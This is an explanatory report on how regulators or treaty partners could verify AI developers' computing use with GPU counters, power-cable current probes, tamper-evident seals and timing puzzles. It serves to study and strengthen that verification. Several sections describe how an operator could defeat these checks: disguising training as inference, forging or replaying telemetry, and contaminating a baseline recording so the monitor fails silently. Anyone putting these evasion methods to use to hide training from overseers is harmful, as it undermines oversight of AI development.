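# Measuring AI development from outside the developer's control

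## What puts a measurement out of the developer's reach

External measurement of AI development means checking what an AI developer does using readings that the developer cannot freely alter. The developer is the organisation that trains an AI model or offers it to users. The verifier is whoever relies on the readings, which may be a regulator, an auditor or, under a treaty, another state. The instruments range from counters inside chips to power meters on a building's supply cable, and many are still proposals or laboratory set-ups.

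Present rules depend mostly on what developers report about themselves. The EU AI Act, for example, places extra duties on general-purpose models whose training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations. (A floating-point operation, the usual unit for amounts of computing, is a single calculation, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part.) Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the United States and the UK all relied on developers' own figures and had no independent technical way to check them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's 2025 brief, *Verification of Frontier AI*, also treats self-reporting as no substitute for outside checks. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, distinguishes monitoring, which produces a report of what happened, from verification, which produces evidence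 that the report is true.

### A data centre that declares only inference

Suppose a data centre's operator declares that its machines serve only inference, and a verifier wants to know whether they also train models. The operator is the organisation that runs the machines, which may be the developer or a cloud company that rents out hardware.

The machines contain AI accelerators, chips that carry out huge numbers of floating-point operations in parallel. Most are graphics processing units, or GPUs. A model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output for a given input. Inference is running a finished model to produce outputs, without changing the weights.

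Training changes a model's weights in repeated steps. In each step, the model makes predictions on a batch of examples (the forward pass), the backward pass calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error, and the weight update applies those changes. Inference has only a forward pass (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026, *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*). The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so training needs roughly three times as much energy as inference for the same amount of text, according to *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026). Hidden training therefore leaves physical traces, but the operator can spread them out or mix them with other work, and no raw reading directly identifies training.

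*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) treats verification as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the data centre is running the work its operator declared, and the alternative is that a training run has replaced the declared inference. The test can wrongly flag an honest operator or pass a dishonest one. Its false-alarm rate is the share of honest activity that it flags. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, plans its checks around the probabilities of these same two errors and generally keeps the chance of a false alarm very small, for instance 1%.

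Even a 1% false-alarm rate can lead to many false accusations. Kimpson and colleagues apply that rate to five-minute stretches. A day has 288 of these, so a verifier who acted on every flag would accuse one honest site about three times a day. For a full day of observation, they set the rate at 0.1% per run instead.

### Sensor, read path, interpretation, coverage

The verifier's verdict about the machines depends on four links, and each can fail while the others hold. The sensor turns a physical quantity into a number. The read path is everything the number passes through on its way to the verifier. Interpretation turns the number into a claim about what the machines were doing. Coverage is the share of the relevant hardware that anyone measures.

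A power meter can fail to detect AI training even if nobody tampers with it. Training on many GPUs alternates about once a second between heavy computing and a lull in which the chips exchange results, and Kimpson and colleagues look for this rhythm in a facility's power draw. In their simulations, averaging the meter's readings over a full second weakens the rhythm by a factor of about 100, which makes even an accurate meter nearly useless for this purpose. The operator also controls the electrical equipment between the chips and the meter, and enough energy storage there would flatten the load and erase the signal.

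A developer's own numbers are weakest between the sensor and the person reading them. Software under the operator's control collects GPU telemetry, meaning readings of the GPU's activity such as power draw, temperature and utilisation. Gargiulo and Kulp note that this software could fabricate readings, or replay those of a permitted job while a hidden one runs. Better analysis of the reported readings cannot fix this. They propose instead that the verifier clamp its own current probe around the cables that power the GPU. This would bypass the operator's software, but they add that the probe would also need protection against tampering.

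Cryptography helps with part of the read path. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a digital signature for a given message, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. If a chip signs its readings, nobody can change them in transit without invalidating the signature. A cryptographic hash is a short string that a fixed procedure computes from data of any length. Finding other data with the same hash is infeasible in practice, so a developer who hands over a file's hash cannot later pass off a different file as the original. A hash also hides the content. The network recorder in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) is meant to pass on hashes of a data centre's traffic but none of the readable text.

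Neither tool ensures that a reading is true. If a false number has a valid signature, it was already false when it was signed. Rahman and Tajdari therefore list three requirements for trusting chip telemetry: a source of readings that the operator cannot alter, signatures with a safeguard against replay, and attestation of the monitoring program (a signed statement from the hardware about which software it has loaded).

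Even with the sensor and read path intact, the readings can still be misinterpreted, as Kimpson (2026) shows in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. He clamped a probe to one GPU, recorded its current during permitted work, and built a monitor that flags anything that does not resemble those recordings. With complete recordings, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of hidden training in a day's test. Kimpson then trained the monitor on recordings without idle time but set its alarm threshold using recordings that included it. Because idling was unlike the training recordings, the threshold rose, and the monitor missed all 188 episodes.

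The monitor also raised no alarm on the declared work, so a verifier would have thought that it was working and that the operator was honest. Kimpson calls this a silent failure. When he left idle time out of both sets of recordings, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the GPU sat idle, which made it useless, but a verifier would have noticed the failure. An operator could cause a silent failure on purpose by running training while the verifier made the reference recordings.

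Interpretation also has a more basic limit, because different activities can produce similar signals. Kimpson and colleagues' facility meter detects a periodic schedule, so other loads with a similar cycle also trigger it. Ansari adds that the signatures of training and inference may grow more alike as the two converge.

Coverage matters so much in the example because "only inference" is a claim that no training happened. A reading from one GPU can show that training happened there, but it can't rule out training on the others. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes establishing such negative claims by adding the operations in all verified workloads to the capacity of chips that verifiably sat idle, then comparing the total with what the whole data centre could have done. Any capacity left unaccounted for could have been used for hidden work. At a site with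 100,000 GPUs, a 2% gap equals the output of 2,000 of them. That is within the range that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls large-scale, which is thousands of high-end chips running for several months. The total also includes only hardware that the verifier knows about, so it misses unregistered chips in another building.

Baker and colleagues divide the whole task along similar lines. The verifier has to check that declared uses are what the operator says they are and comply with the rules, that declared clusters do nothing else, and that there are no undeclared clusters. They observe that a violator who wants to stay hidden will cheat where the check is least likely to catch it, so a regime's chance of detecting a violation is roughly that of its weakest check. They make an exception for a violator who commits a small breach in several places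 at once.

The same reasoning applies to the four links. Suppose the verifier seals an excellent meter onto the data centre's supply cable. The operator may still be able to alter the readings in transit, disguise training as inference, or train somewhere else. Signing the readings removes the first option. If interpretation of the readings then detects 20% of disguised training, the whole arrangement detects about 20%, even with a perfect meter and signature.

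### Tenant and operator

The protection a link needs depends on who might attack it. Rahman and Tajdari distinguish a cloud tenant from a hardware operator. The tenant rents GPU time and controls only the programs it runs. The chips, the operating system, and the software that divides machines among customers belong to the cloud company. The operator controls all the software and decides which job runs where.

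Their classifier reads nine standard GPU counters once a second and distinguishes training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. A cloud company can use it to monitor tenants more or less as it stands, because the company collects the counters and a tenant can only change how its workload behaves. Using the same program on the same chips to monitor an operator requires additional hardware guarantees that the operator cannot switch off or alter the counters, or feed invented readings into the channel. Ansari rates the existing counters as the weakest basis for on-chip metering against a determined adversary, because designers made them for debugging and left them accessible through firmware. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Saleh K. (2026) looks for signals that would remain informative even if neither the GPU nor its host computer were trustworthy.

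A measurement that works against a tenant is therefore useful to a verifier only as far as the verifier trusts the cloud company. A developer that runs its own data centres has no such intermediary. Even honest cloud companies can miss a large training run, because a tenant may split it among several of them so that each sees a job below the reporting threshold.

### Tamper-evident and tamper-proof

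A tamper-proof device prevents interference, while a tamper-evident device may not prevent it but retains a trace that an inspection can find. Tamper evidence is weaker but easier to build. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), a Washington think tank, suggested it as a feasible next step for AI chips, sufficient where someone can occasionally inspect the hardware, with tamper-proofing to follow in later generations.

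Ansari argues that tamper evidence is the right general standard, based on who would attack. Commercial firms that want to avoid licences or reports would mostly attack software, and signed firmware can in principle deal with much of that. Well-funded groups outside government could physically attack selected chips. States have laboratories that can open a chip and edit its circuits, but only one chip at a time, and doing this to thousands of chips is economically implausible. Protection therefore has to make circumvention cost more than compliance for firms and private groups, and leave evidence when a state tampers. Ansari's model is nuclear safeguards, where inspectors check the seal on a container for evidence of tampering and get a yes-or-no result, though the seal does not stop anyone from opening the container. The IAEA verified about 27,900 seals in 2021.

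The statistics of sampling support the argument for large training runs. The IAEA's glossary gives the number of items $n$ that an inspector should check out of $N$ as

$$n = N\left(1-\beta^{1/D}\right)$$

where $D$ is the number of items a violator must have tampered with to reach its goal, and $\beta$ is the chance of missing all of them that the inspector will accept. Take 10,000 GPUs with a sealed sensor on each, and let $\beta$ be 5%. If the hidden run needs 1,000 GPUs, checking 30 randomly chosen seals is enough. If it needs only 10, the inspector has to check 2,589. The formula assumes that every broken seal is recognisable as broken, which for new devices is a matter for testing.

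Ansari considers a backdoor added during design or manufacture the more serious threat from states, and an intact tamper-evident seal is no evidence against one. A broken seal may also be found too late. Ansari notes, as a limit of the nuclear comparison, that people can copy model weights but not uranium. An inspector who finds a broken seal after the training run has ended has caught the violator but has not recovered the model. Devices that hold a signing key are a harder case than plain meters because whoever extracts the key can sign false readings until the next inspection. Tamper evidence therefore looks adequate when the time between inspections is shorter than a training run, and doubtful otherwise.

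### What measurement costs

Equipment is the most obvious expense, and its cost is the least certain. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports expert estimates for hardware that states could use to verify each other's AI work. The lowest estimates are tens of millions of dollars and two years, but some experts thought it could not be done at all.

Some measurements also slow the workload being measured. Rahman and Tajdari chose their nine counters because reading them does not measurably slow the workload. Another research group used a detailed profiling tool for a similar purpose, and it added 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time, so a one-hour job would take 13 to 54 hours.

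Instruments outside the chip need people to look after them. Gargiulo and Kulp expect their probe to require physical access and probably continuous on-site monitoring by the authority. For scale, the IAEA has a core group of about 275 inspectors it regularly sends into the field, and in 2024 it carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations.

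The last drawback is that outside measurement can expose secrets. Competitors and foreign governments would most like to steal weights, training data and algorithms, and Baker and colleagues treat confidentiality as a condition for any agreement between states. Measuring only power or temperature reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier attacks in which researchers recovered a neural network's architecture and weights from similar physical signals. A developer who accepts a fast probe on its power cables therefore has good reason to ask who keeps the raw recordings.

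## Activity counters inside the chip

Every Nvidia GPU since the Pascal generation of 2016 measures its own activity, and software on the host computer can read the measurements through the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML). Operators already collect these readings routinely. In *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring*, Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues (2026) monitored 208 H100 GPUs in a German university cluster for four weeks, sampling once a minute. A verifier trying to recognise training could therefore start with existing sensors. Rahman and Tajdari tested how well nine of these readings identify training, using both ordinary and disguised workloads.

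### Nine readings a second

Two of the nine readings show how busy the GPU's computing units and memory are. The others are the amount of memory in use, the power draw, the temperature, the clock speeds of the computing units and the memory, and the data flowing in each direction over PCIe, the link between the GPU and its host computer. None of the readings contains any part of the model, its training data or its code.

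A profiling tool gives much finer detail. A GPU runs a model as a long series of kernels, small programs that each carry out one step, such as multiplying two matrices. Nvidia's profiler, Nsight Compute, can record how many operations each kernel performed and how many bytes it loaded. In *Wave*, Xu, Gong and colleagues (2026) used such counts to check claims about a model's size. The dimensions of a model's layers determine how much work each matrix multiplication takes, so the counts narrow the range of possible model sizes.

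The code for these experiments, sept-usc's *Wave*, searches for a model that would break the claimed limit and still produce the recorded counts. Suppose a cloud company promises its customers a model of at least a certain size. If a smaller model also fits the counts, the evidence does not support the promise. The tests set the claimed limit 25% below and 25% above the true size and check whether the program gives the right answer.

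A claim about size is more specific than a claim that a GPU is training, and checking it slows the work more. According to Rahman and Tajdari, Wave's 24 counters add 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time, an overhead that their own nine readings avoid. This overhead matters less for a spot check. Wave's test of a minimum size needs only two generated tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes), so a verifier could profile a moment of work and let the rest run at full speed. To detect covert training, a verifier needs a reading that can stay on without slowing the work too much, because it does not know when the training will happen.

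### Why training looks different

A busy inference server can run a GPU at full capacity, as training can, so a GPU does not necessarily draw three times as much power during training, even though training uses three times as much energy for the same amount of text. Rahman and Tajdari measured the arithmetic intensity (the number of operations per byte moved to or from memory) of 286 configurations of non-training work on an H100, and 101 of them (35%) fell within the range of training. The closest match was the stage in which a language model processes a prompt, before it starts generating text.

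A snapshot therefore can't separate the two, so the classifier relies on how the readings change over time. Training repeats the same procedure throughout the run, while inference depends on when requests arrive, so it has bursts and idle stretches. Rahman and Tajdari calculate 166 features from each 30-second window. Most are simple statistics such as averages and spreads. Others measure how closely readings resemble those up to 20 seconds earlier, whether the power draw has a regular cycle, how memory use grows and levels off, and how much of the window the GPU spends idle. One reading per second is too few to resolve cycles shorter than two seconds, so individual training steps often blur together and only slower patterns remain visible.

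The classifier is a random forest, a set of 400 decision trees whose combined output gives a probability. In the version meant for deployment, one forest separates AI work from other work, and a second separates training from other AI work. The second forest is not given absolute levels of power, memory or clock speed. This stops it from memorising the levels typical of particular GPUs and models, and means an evader gains nothing by imitating the power level of an inference chip. A simpler classifier that only adds up weighted features reached 89.8% accuracy, against 98.2% for the forest, which shows that much of the information is in combinations of features.

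### What the classifier got right

The data come from 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a data-centre GPU. Rahman and Tajdari count 162 distinct workloads, but the categories in their table add up to 149. Training accounts for 867 runs, including language models with up to 70 billion parameters (weights). Another 352 runs are inference, and the remaining 185 include scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and idle GPUs. The runs total about 117 GPU-hours, or five GPU-minutes each on average, a tiny fraction of what a commercial training run uses.

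The classifier correctly labelled 98.2% of the 30-second windows in test runs that were not used to build it. It detected 98.9% of the windows that contained AI training (its recall) and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. Rahman and Tajdari present these figures as a baseline in which nobody tries to evade detection. But 421 of the 1,404 runs were disguised training, and the test covered all but eight runs, so the figures must include at least 413 disguised runs.

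Classifiers worked well on new hardware when their training data were varied. When Rahman and Tajdari left one GPU model out and trained on the other eight, accuracy on the omitted model was at least 99.4%. But a classifier trained on a single consumer GPU often scored below 50% on data-centre GPUs, no better than chance. A regulator would need reference recordings from a range of chips, but not from every site or every new product.

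### Five rounds against an evader

Rahman and Tajdari then ran five rounds of tests. In each round, they wrote new ways to disguise training, measured how often the existing classifier still detected it, and retrained the classifier with the new examples. This produced 20 families of evasion strategies. To simulate a strategy the verifier has never seen, they also trained the classifier on every family except one and tested it on the one left out. The ranges below run from the best-hidden strategy to the worst-hidden.

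| Round | Caught before retraining | Caught after retraining on other strategies only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4, one GPU | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several GPUs | 71–100% | 99.6–100% |
| 5, evader knows the classifier | 6–100% | 43–87% |

Once the classifier had examples of a strategy, it caught that strategy every time. When it had no examples from a family, it caught an average of 95.2% across the 18 families from the first four rounds, counting each family equally. It caught only 59% of one family and 80% of another.

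In the fifth round, the evader could examine the classifier's internals, and its best strategy escaped detection 94% of the time. After retraining on other strategies from that round, the classifier caught 87% of one family of strategies and 43% of the other. Rahman and Tajdari call this a disaster scenario, comparable to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing its classifier. It may be more likely than that comparison suggests, because they have released their classifier and invited others to attack it. To prevent this, a verifier would have to train its own version and keep it secret.

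The recovery after each round also depended on labelled examples of the new evasion strategy, which a real verifier would lack. Rahman and Tajdari knew which runs were disguised training because they had written them. A real verifier would have to discover the strategy some other way before retraining could help.

Strategies that spread training over several GPUs did worst, which is encouraging because training large models requires many GPUs. Rahman and Tajdari attribute this partly to the distinctive traffic between GPUs during training. None of their nine readings measures traffic on NVLink, the direct connection between GPUs, so the classifier can only have detected it indirectly, for example through its effect on power and utilisation. They tested at most eight GPUs in a single machine. Training across many machines uses different connections, and they expect it to remain distinctive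 but have not measured it.

How often evasion succeeds is clearer than how much it burdens the evader. Hiding training by doing less of it at a time makes the run longer or requires more GPUs, and Rahman and Tajdari argue that this would be uneconomic for the largest models. They do not report how much each strategy slows training, and they leave the penalty for an evader who knows the classifier to future work.

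They did measure one side effect by comparing a desktop computer's GPU-reported power with a smart plug's reading at the wall. The difference, which is the power drawn by the rest of the computer, was 68 to 80 watts for ordinary AI and scientific workloads. It rose to 180 to 230 watts under four of the evasion strategies because the disguise kept the computer's main processor busy. The GPU's own readings did not show this increase, so a verifier with both sources would have had a second chance to detect the evasion.

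The plug also provided a check on the power sensor. In the 13 undisguised workloads, each additional watt reported by the GPU corresponded to about 0.97 additional watts at the wall, though individual readings varied widely around that trend. An independent check is useful because, according to *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Nvidia's manual gives an accuracy of ±5% for the power readings of two old chip generations, Fermi and Kepler, but none for the total-energy counter of the chip in the A100.

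### How many alarms would be right

Covert training would presumably be rare, so most alarms could be false even with an accurate classifier. Suppose a verifier classifies each of 10,000 runs once, and 100 of them are training. With a recall of 98.9%, the classifier catches about 99 of the 100. It also wrongly flags 3.06% of the other 9,900, or about 303 runs. About a quarter of the 402 alarms are therefore correct.

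In general, if $p$ is the share of runs that are training, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-alarm rate, then

$$\text{share of alarms that are right}=\frac{rp}{rp+f(1-p)}$$

Rahman and Tajdari report that 97.4% of their classifier's alarms were correct in a collection where most runs were training. If training made up 1% of runs, the same recall and false-alarm rate would make only 25% of alarms correct. Raising that share to 90% would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.11%, nearly thirty times lower than the reported rate. At the reported rate, if all the training runs used the hardest strategy to detect, the classifier would catch only about 43% of them, and one alarm in eight would be correct.

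If only one in four flagged runs is a true match, a flag is poor grounds for accusing an operator but a good starting point for an investigation. The verifier would have narrowed 10,000 runs to 402 and kept 99 of the 100 that mattered. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens to the operators of the other 303, who have done nothing wrong. Because the classifier outputs a probability, the verifier can also move the alarm threshold without retraining it. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator to choose a low threshold and accept more false alarms, and a cloud company to choose a higher one to avoid bothering its customers.

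The example is simplified because the published rates apply to 30-second windows, and a real run contains many of them. A GPU that serves inference all day fills 2,880 windows, and at the 3.06% rate it would raise about 88 false alarms. A verifier would need a rule for combining windows, such as requiring that most of an hour look like training. Such a rule would remove nearly all false alarms if they fell at random, but watching for longer would not help if they came from a few legitimate workloads that resemble training throughout.

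Rahman and Tajdari also report 100% accuracy on new, undisguised runs when the classifier has seen data from the same GPU models. This is hard to reconcile with the 3.06% false-alarm rate, because they disguised only training, so every false alarm came from undisguised work. The 100% may refer to verdicts on whole runs, which would make the base-rate problem much smaller. Either way, the false-alarm rate in a working data centre remains unknown, because much commercial inference involves answering many users at once and the test did not include such a service.

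### Readings that the operator can forge

All these rates assume that the readings are genuine, but the readings pass through the operator's software. Gargiulo and Kulp consider this the main vulnerability of on-chip counters, apart from any weakness in detection. Saleh K. Monfared and colleagues add that anyone with full control of the host can reset, forge or suppress the counters on the device, and that even the H100 has no built-in way to keep a sealed log. An operator who can replace the readings does not need to disguise its training, however accurate the classifier is.

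Rahman and Tajdari's results hold against an operator only if the operator cannot interfere with the counters or feed in false readings. Software alone cannot guarantee either condition. The three safeguards they ask for (a protected source, signed readings and attested monitoring software) would all have to depend on some part of the hardware that the operator cannot change.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how a chip could sign its measurements. A security module in the chip creates the signing keys and releases the public key before any measurement begins. Meters on the chip collect the readings, ideally inside a secure enclave, a part of the processor designed to prevent the operator from reading or altering it. The security module then signs the readings. The scheme fails if someone tampers with the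 meters or the enclave.

A signed reading could also help measure how much computing a training run used, which is a simpler task than classification. Rules such as the EU's $10^{25}$-operation threshold depend on that amount. O’Gara and colleagues cite an argument by the engineer James Petrie that clock cycles are a good single quantity to meter. A chip can count them easily, they leave less room for tampering than other measures, and they roughly track the number of operations in training. A cycle count needs no classifier and so avoids its false alarms. But it can't distinguish training from inference, so the verifier would need another way to establish which cycles belonged to the training run.

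### Four places to put the protection

Nobody sells a data-centre GPU with a protected way for regulators to read its activity counters. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, compare four ways to build one, and the quicker ones generally offer less security. In their full design, a small, auditable processor checks what the AI chip is doing, and a secure enclosure protects it against physical interference. They consider a tamper-evident enclosure sufficient for verifying past use.

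Ordinary host software backed by the secure enclaves in existing processors would be the fastest option to introduce, but Petrie and Aarne doubt that it would withstand a sophisticated operator with unrestricted physical access.

The counters could also be read by new firmware, the low-level code that runs on the chip itself. Nvidia's GPUs reportedly contain 10 to 40 small general-purpose cores, some of which run a system processor with access to everything in the GPU. In principle, an update could make these cores read the counters and sign the results. Nvidia would have to help, because its chips accept only firmware it has signed. Outsiders would also find it hard to confirm that code on a proprietary chip does what Nvidia says, and attackers with physical access have sometimes defeated the signature check.

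A separate device could reduce this dependence on the manufacturer. Petrie and Aarne favour a modified network card because data-centre operators can already swap cards from different makers and most traffic between machines passes through them. But a device added later is easier for an attacker to detach, and its readings may pass through components that the operator controls, so this approach relies more on the enclosure for security.

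The available enclosures were designed to protect small security processors, so engineers would have to adapt them to the shape and heat of an AI accelerator. In early 2025, only four products, sold by IBM and Private Machines, held the highest rating under the US standard for cryptographic modules. Petrie and Aarne know of no public break of these products, but researchers did break an older IBM module, and nobody has shown publicly how well the current ones would withstand an attack by a state.

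Building the protection into the AI chip is the most secure option but takes the longest. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding it to all leading designs would take one to four years, and that it would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful for the most advanced AI development. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer starts work, so a programme that began at the end of 2026 would finish between 2030 and 2034. Petrie and Aarne wanted deployment by 2027, in time for the large data centres planned for the rest of the decade, so they concentrate on retrofitting.

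They give no price, but their rough guess is that developers would tolerate a 1–2% increase in cost in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulations demanded it and 20% with strong high-level support. For a data centre costing $1 billion, that is $10–20 million, $50 million and $200 million. There is no evidence yet that designers can stay within these limits. O'Gara and colleagues also leave open the cost, the lead time and how to make secure enclaves work across large numbers of GPUs.

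### Signals from a chip that nobody trusts

Saleh K. Monfared and colleagues try to do without protected hardware. Their verifier sends the GPU puzzles and times the answers instead of relying on what the GPU reports about itself. If the GPU is busy with something else, or has filled its memory with a model, a correct answer should arrive late.

Their most practical puzzle tests memory. The verifier first fills 60 of an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory with random data that cannot be compressed. It then sends a new random number at an unpredictable moment within a two-minute interval. To answer, the GPU must combine that number with the stored data in a calculation that reads the data in an unpredictable order. If someone has moved the data to the host computer's memory to make room for a model, the GPU has to fetch it over the slower PCIe link. In 550 measurements on an H100, this added more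 than 350 milliseconds, which the verifier could easily detect. The delay also appeared when the group ran a 72-billion-parameter language model on the same GPU, because the model pushed some of the data out of its memory.

The other three puzzles make the GPU search for particular hash values, carry out a long chain of calculations that it cannot run in parallel, or multiply large matrices. The GPU took longer to solve all three when it was also running a language model. However, the verifier has to send these puzzles continuously to monitor the GPU, and in ten-minute tests they raised power use and noticeably slowed the legitimate model. The memory test had a negligible effect on power use and the model's speed, but it occupied most of the GPU's memory throughout the check.

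Passing the memory test shows that most of the chip's memory holds the verifier's data, which leaves little room for a large model. An honest company that serves a large model would fail, and the test does not distinguish training from inference. It therefore looks best suited to chips that an operator has declared idle, where any substantial use of the memory would be a violation.

A verifier could not yet set a threshold with a known error rate. The group shows that answer times differ clearly under laboratory conditions but has not measured how often the test would flag an honest operator or miss a dishonest one. The method also cannot identify which individual GPU answered. An additional fingerprint, based on small rounding differences in arithmetic, identifies the model of GPU but is the same for every chip of that model. The group tolerates the possibility that another GPU of the same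 type might do the work, but a verifier trying to account for every chip in a data centre could not.

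## A current probe on the chip's power cable

A current probe takes its reading from the cable that feeds the GPU, so the operator's software never handles it. The usual instrument is a Rogowski coil, a flexible loop of wound wire that closes around the cable without touching the metal inside. A current surrounds its cable with a magnetic field, and when the current changes, the changing field produces a voltage in the coil:

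$$v=\frac{\mu_0 N A}{l}\,\frac{dI}{dt}$$

Here $dI/dt$ is how fast the current changes, $N$ is the number of turns in the coil, $A$ is the area of each turn, $l$ is the length of the winding and $\mu_0$ is a physical constant. A small circuit adds up the voltage over time to recover the current, and a digitiser turns it into numbers. If the verifier owns the coil, circuit and digitiser, the reading doesn't pass through any of the operator's equipment.

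A steady current produces no voltage in the coil, and the probes in the two studies below pick up only fluctuations faster than 34 cycles per second. They therefore record the pattern of the fluctuations, which depends on the kind of calculation, but can't measure how much electricity a GPU uses or how much computing it does in total.

### The dip at the weight update

Gargiulo and Kulp found that training is easiest to recognise at the weight update, a step that inference lacks. The current fluctuates fairly evenly during the forward and backward passes. During the update it fluctuates less, and more of the remaining fluctuation is at low frequencies.

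The dataset contains 930 five-second recordings from a single Nvidia H200: 510 of training, 170 of inference and 250 of other work, such as sorting and plain matrix multiplication. The AI recordings came from 17 openly available language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters. Each model used the same batch size for training and inference, so the two kinds of recording differed only in the task.

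Their classifier, like the one for telemetry, used two random forests in sequence. Its inputs were 30 features of the signal, none of which depends on the overall size of the current. On models left out of its training data, it was right 97% of the time, compared with 55% for always guessing "training".

The equipment does not need to be especially fast, because almost all of the signal lies below 20,000 cycles per second. When Gargiulo and Kulp cut the sampling rate from about 10 million readings a second to 38,000, accuracy fell only from 96.6% to 94.6%.

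The inference recordings cover only prompt processing. This is an important gap because a working chatbot also generates text token by token, which loads the GPU differently.

### What disguise costs the evader

Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised the training programs as inference in four ways and made 680 more recordings. They tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three. It detected three of the disguises at least 99% of the time and the fourth between 48% and 88% of the time.

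The fourth disguise used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adapts a finished model by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. Decoy inference surrounded the training, so the weight update filled only about 1% of each recording. The forests calculate their features over the full five seconds, so such a short event hardly changes them.

Gargiulo and Kulp therefore added a rule that searches for the dip itself:

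$$\text{dip depth}=1-\frac{\text{signal level in the quietest 20 milliseconds}}{\text{median signal level}}$$

The depth is close to zero during steady forward and backward passes, and was typically about 0.68 in the disguised recordings. The rule reclassifies a recording as training if the depth exceeds a threshold (0.32 to 0.47, depending on the version of the classifier) and most of the dip's power is at low frequencies, which distinguishes the dip from ordinary idling. This raised detection to at least 98%. But Gargiulo and Kulp designed the rule for this disguise, so the 98% is weaker evidence about unforeseen disguises than the 99% for the other three. The rule also caused some extra false alarms on recordings they had not used to set its threshold.

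They also measured how much a disguise slows the evader's training, which Rahman and Tajdari's telemetry study had left open. On four of the models, the disguises reduced training speed by 28% to 69% compared with ordinary full fine-tuning. A disguised run would therefore take 1.4 to 3.3 times as long, or need 1.4 to 3.3 times as many GPUs.

That loss would matter to a commercial developer in a race, but a state might accept it. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that even a doubling of training time may not deter a government determined to break an agreement. They had feared that a developer could fool this kind of measurement by accepting a slowdown of about 20%. Gargiulo and Kulp's results are more favorable to the verifier, though they tried only four disguises and do not consider them a comprehensive test.

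### Recording the permitted work instead

A classifier trained in one laboratory may not work in another. Kimpson trained two classifiers on Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings and tested them on his own, which also came from an H200. The first, trained only on undisguised work, missed a run in which training shared the GPU with inference. The second, also trained on disguised work, caught that run but labelled all of his prompt-processing recordings as training. It would have repeatedly flagged an honest company that answered long prompts. Differences between the two laboratories' digitisers may explain part of this, since Kimpson reached only 91% accuracy on Gargiulo and Kulp's own data.

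Scher and Thiergart had proposed a way around the problem, in which inspectors get temporary access to the operator's code, confirm that the chips are doing permitted work, and record the signal as a baseline. After that, inspectors only need to check that the signal still matches. An evader then has to imitate the signal of that specific job, which is harder than just not looking like training.

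Kimpson believes his is the first test of this idea with sensors outside the chip. He recorded 23.4 hours of current from one GPU while it idled, served a language model, trained one openly, and trained one under five kinds of disguise. His detector is an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the data at random and gives a high score to recordings that take few splits to separate from the rest. He trained it only on permitted work (idling, processing prompts and generating text). He then set the alarm threshold at the score that 95% of a second set of permitted recordings stayed below.

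The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained prohibited training, disguised or not, although it had never been given an example of training. The shared-GPU run that the first classifier had missed came closest to being missed again, with a lowest score only slightly above the threshold.

Kimpson also ran the detector as a continuous monitor over a separate day of recordings. It examined a new window every second and raised an alarm when three of five consecutive windows were suspicious. It detected all 188 hidden episodes, which lasted from 5 seconds to 4 minutes and alternated with declared inference. The median delay was 3.0 seconds, excluding 47 episodes that began while an alarm was already on. The detector raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of honestly declared work.

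An alarm from this monitor means only that the GPU is doing something the operator did not declare. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared work that had nothing to do with AI. It also flagged a training program that discarded every weight update and so produced no new model. The method therefore suits an agreement under which operators must declare everything they run. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which prompts questions but does not by itself establish a violation.

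### Who supervises the baseline

The operator controls the chip on which the verifier records the baseline, and training a model during the recording can cause a silent failure.

This happens because the alarm threshold is set at the score that only the most unusual 5% of the baseline recordings exceed. If training makes up about 5% of those recordings, it fills that top 5% and raises the threshold. In Kimpson's test, detection of the best-hidden run then fell from 100% to zero. The higher threshold also reduces the number of alarms on permitted work, so the monitor appears to work better.

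Training can also contaminate the recordings that the detector learns from to recognize what is normal. When full fine-tuning made up 7% of these recordings, the detector no longer flagged any full fine-tuning, though it still flagged all LoRA training.

A verifier can test the monitor by running known training and checking that the alarm goes off. This would have exposed the failure described at the start of this report, in which idle time had raised the threshold, because that monitor flagged only 0.17% of openly run training. It would not have exposed the contaminated threshold, because that monitor still flagged more than 99% of openly run training and missed only the hidden run. The test therefore has to use training that resembles permitted work as closely as a real evader's would.

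The verifier, not the operator, therefore has to control the baseline recording and know what the chip is running at the time. That requires access to code, which a probe on a cable otherwise makes unnecessary. Scher and Thiergart suggest giving inspectors harmless input data and consider extreme precautions, such as having inspectors live on site with restricted communication home.

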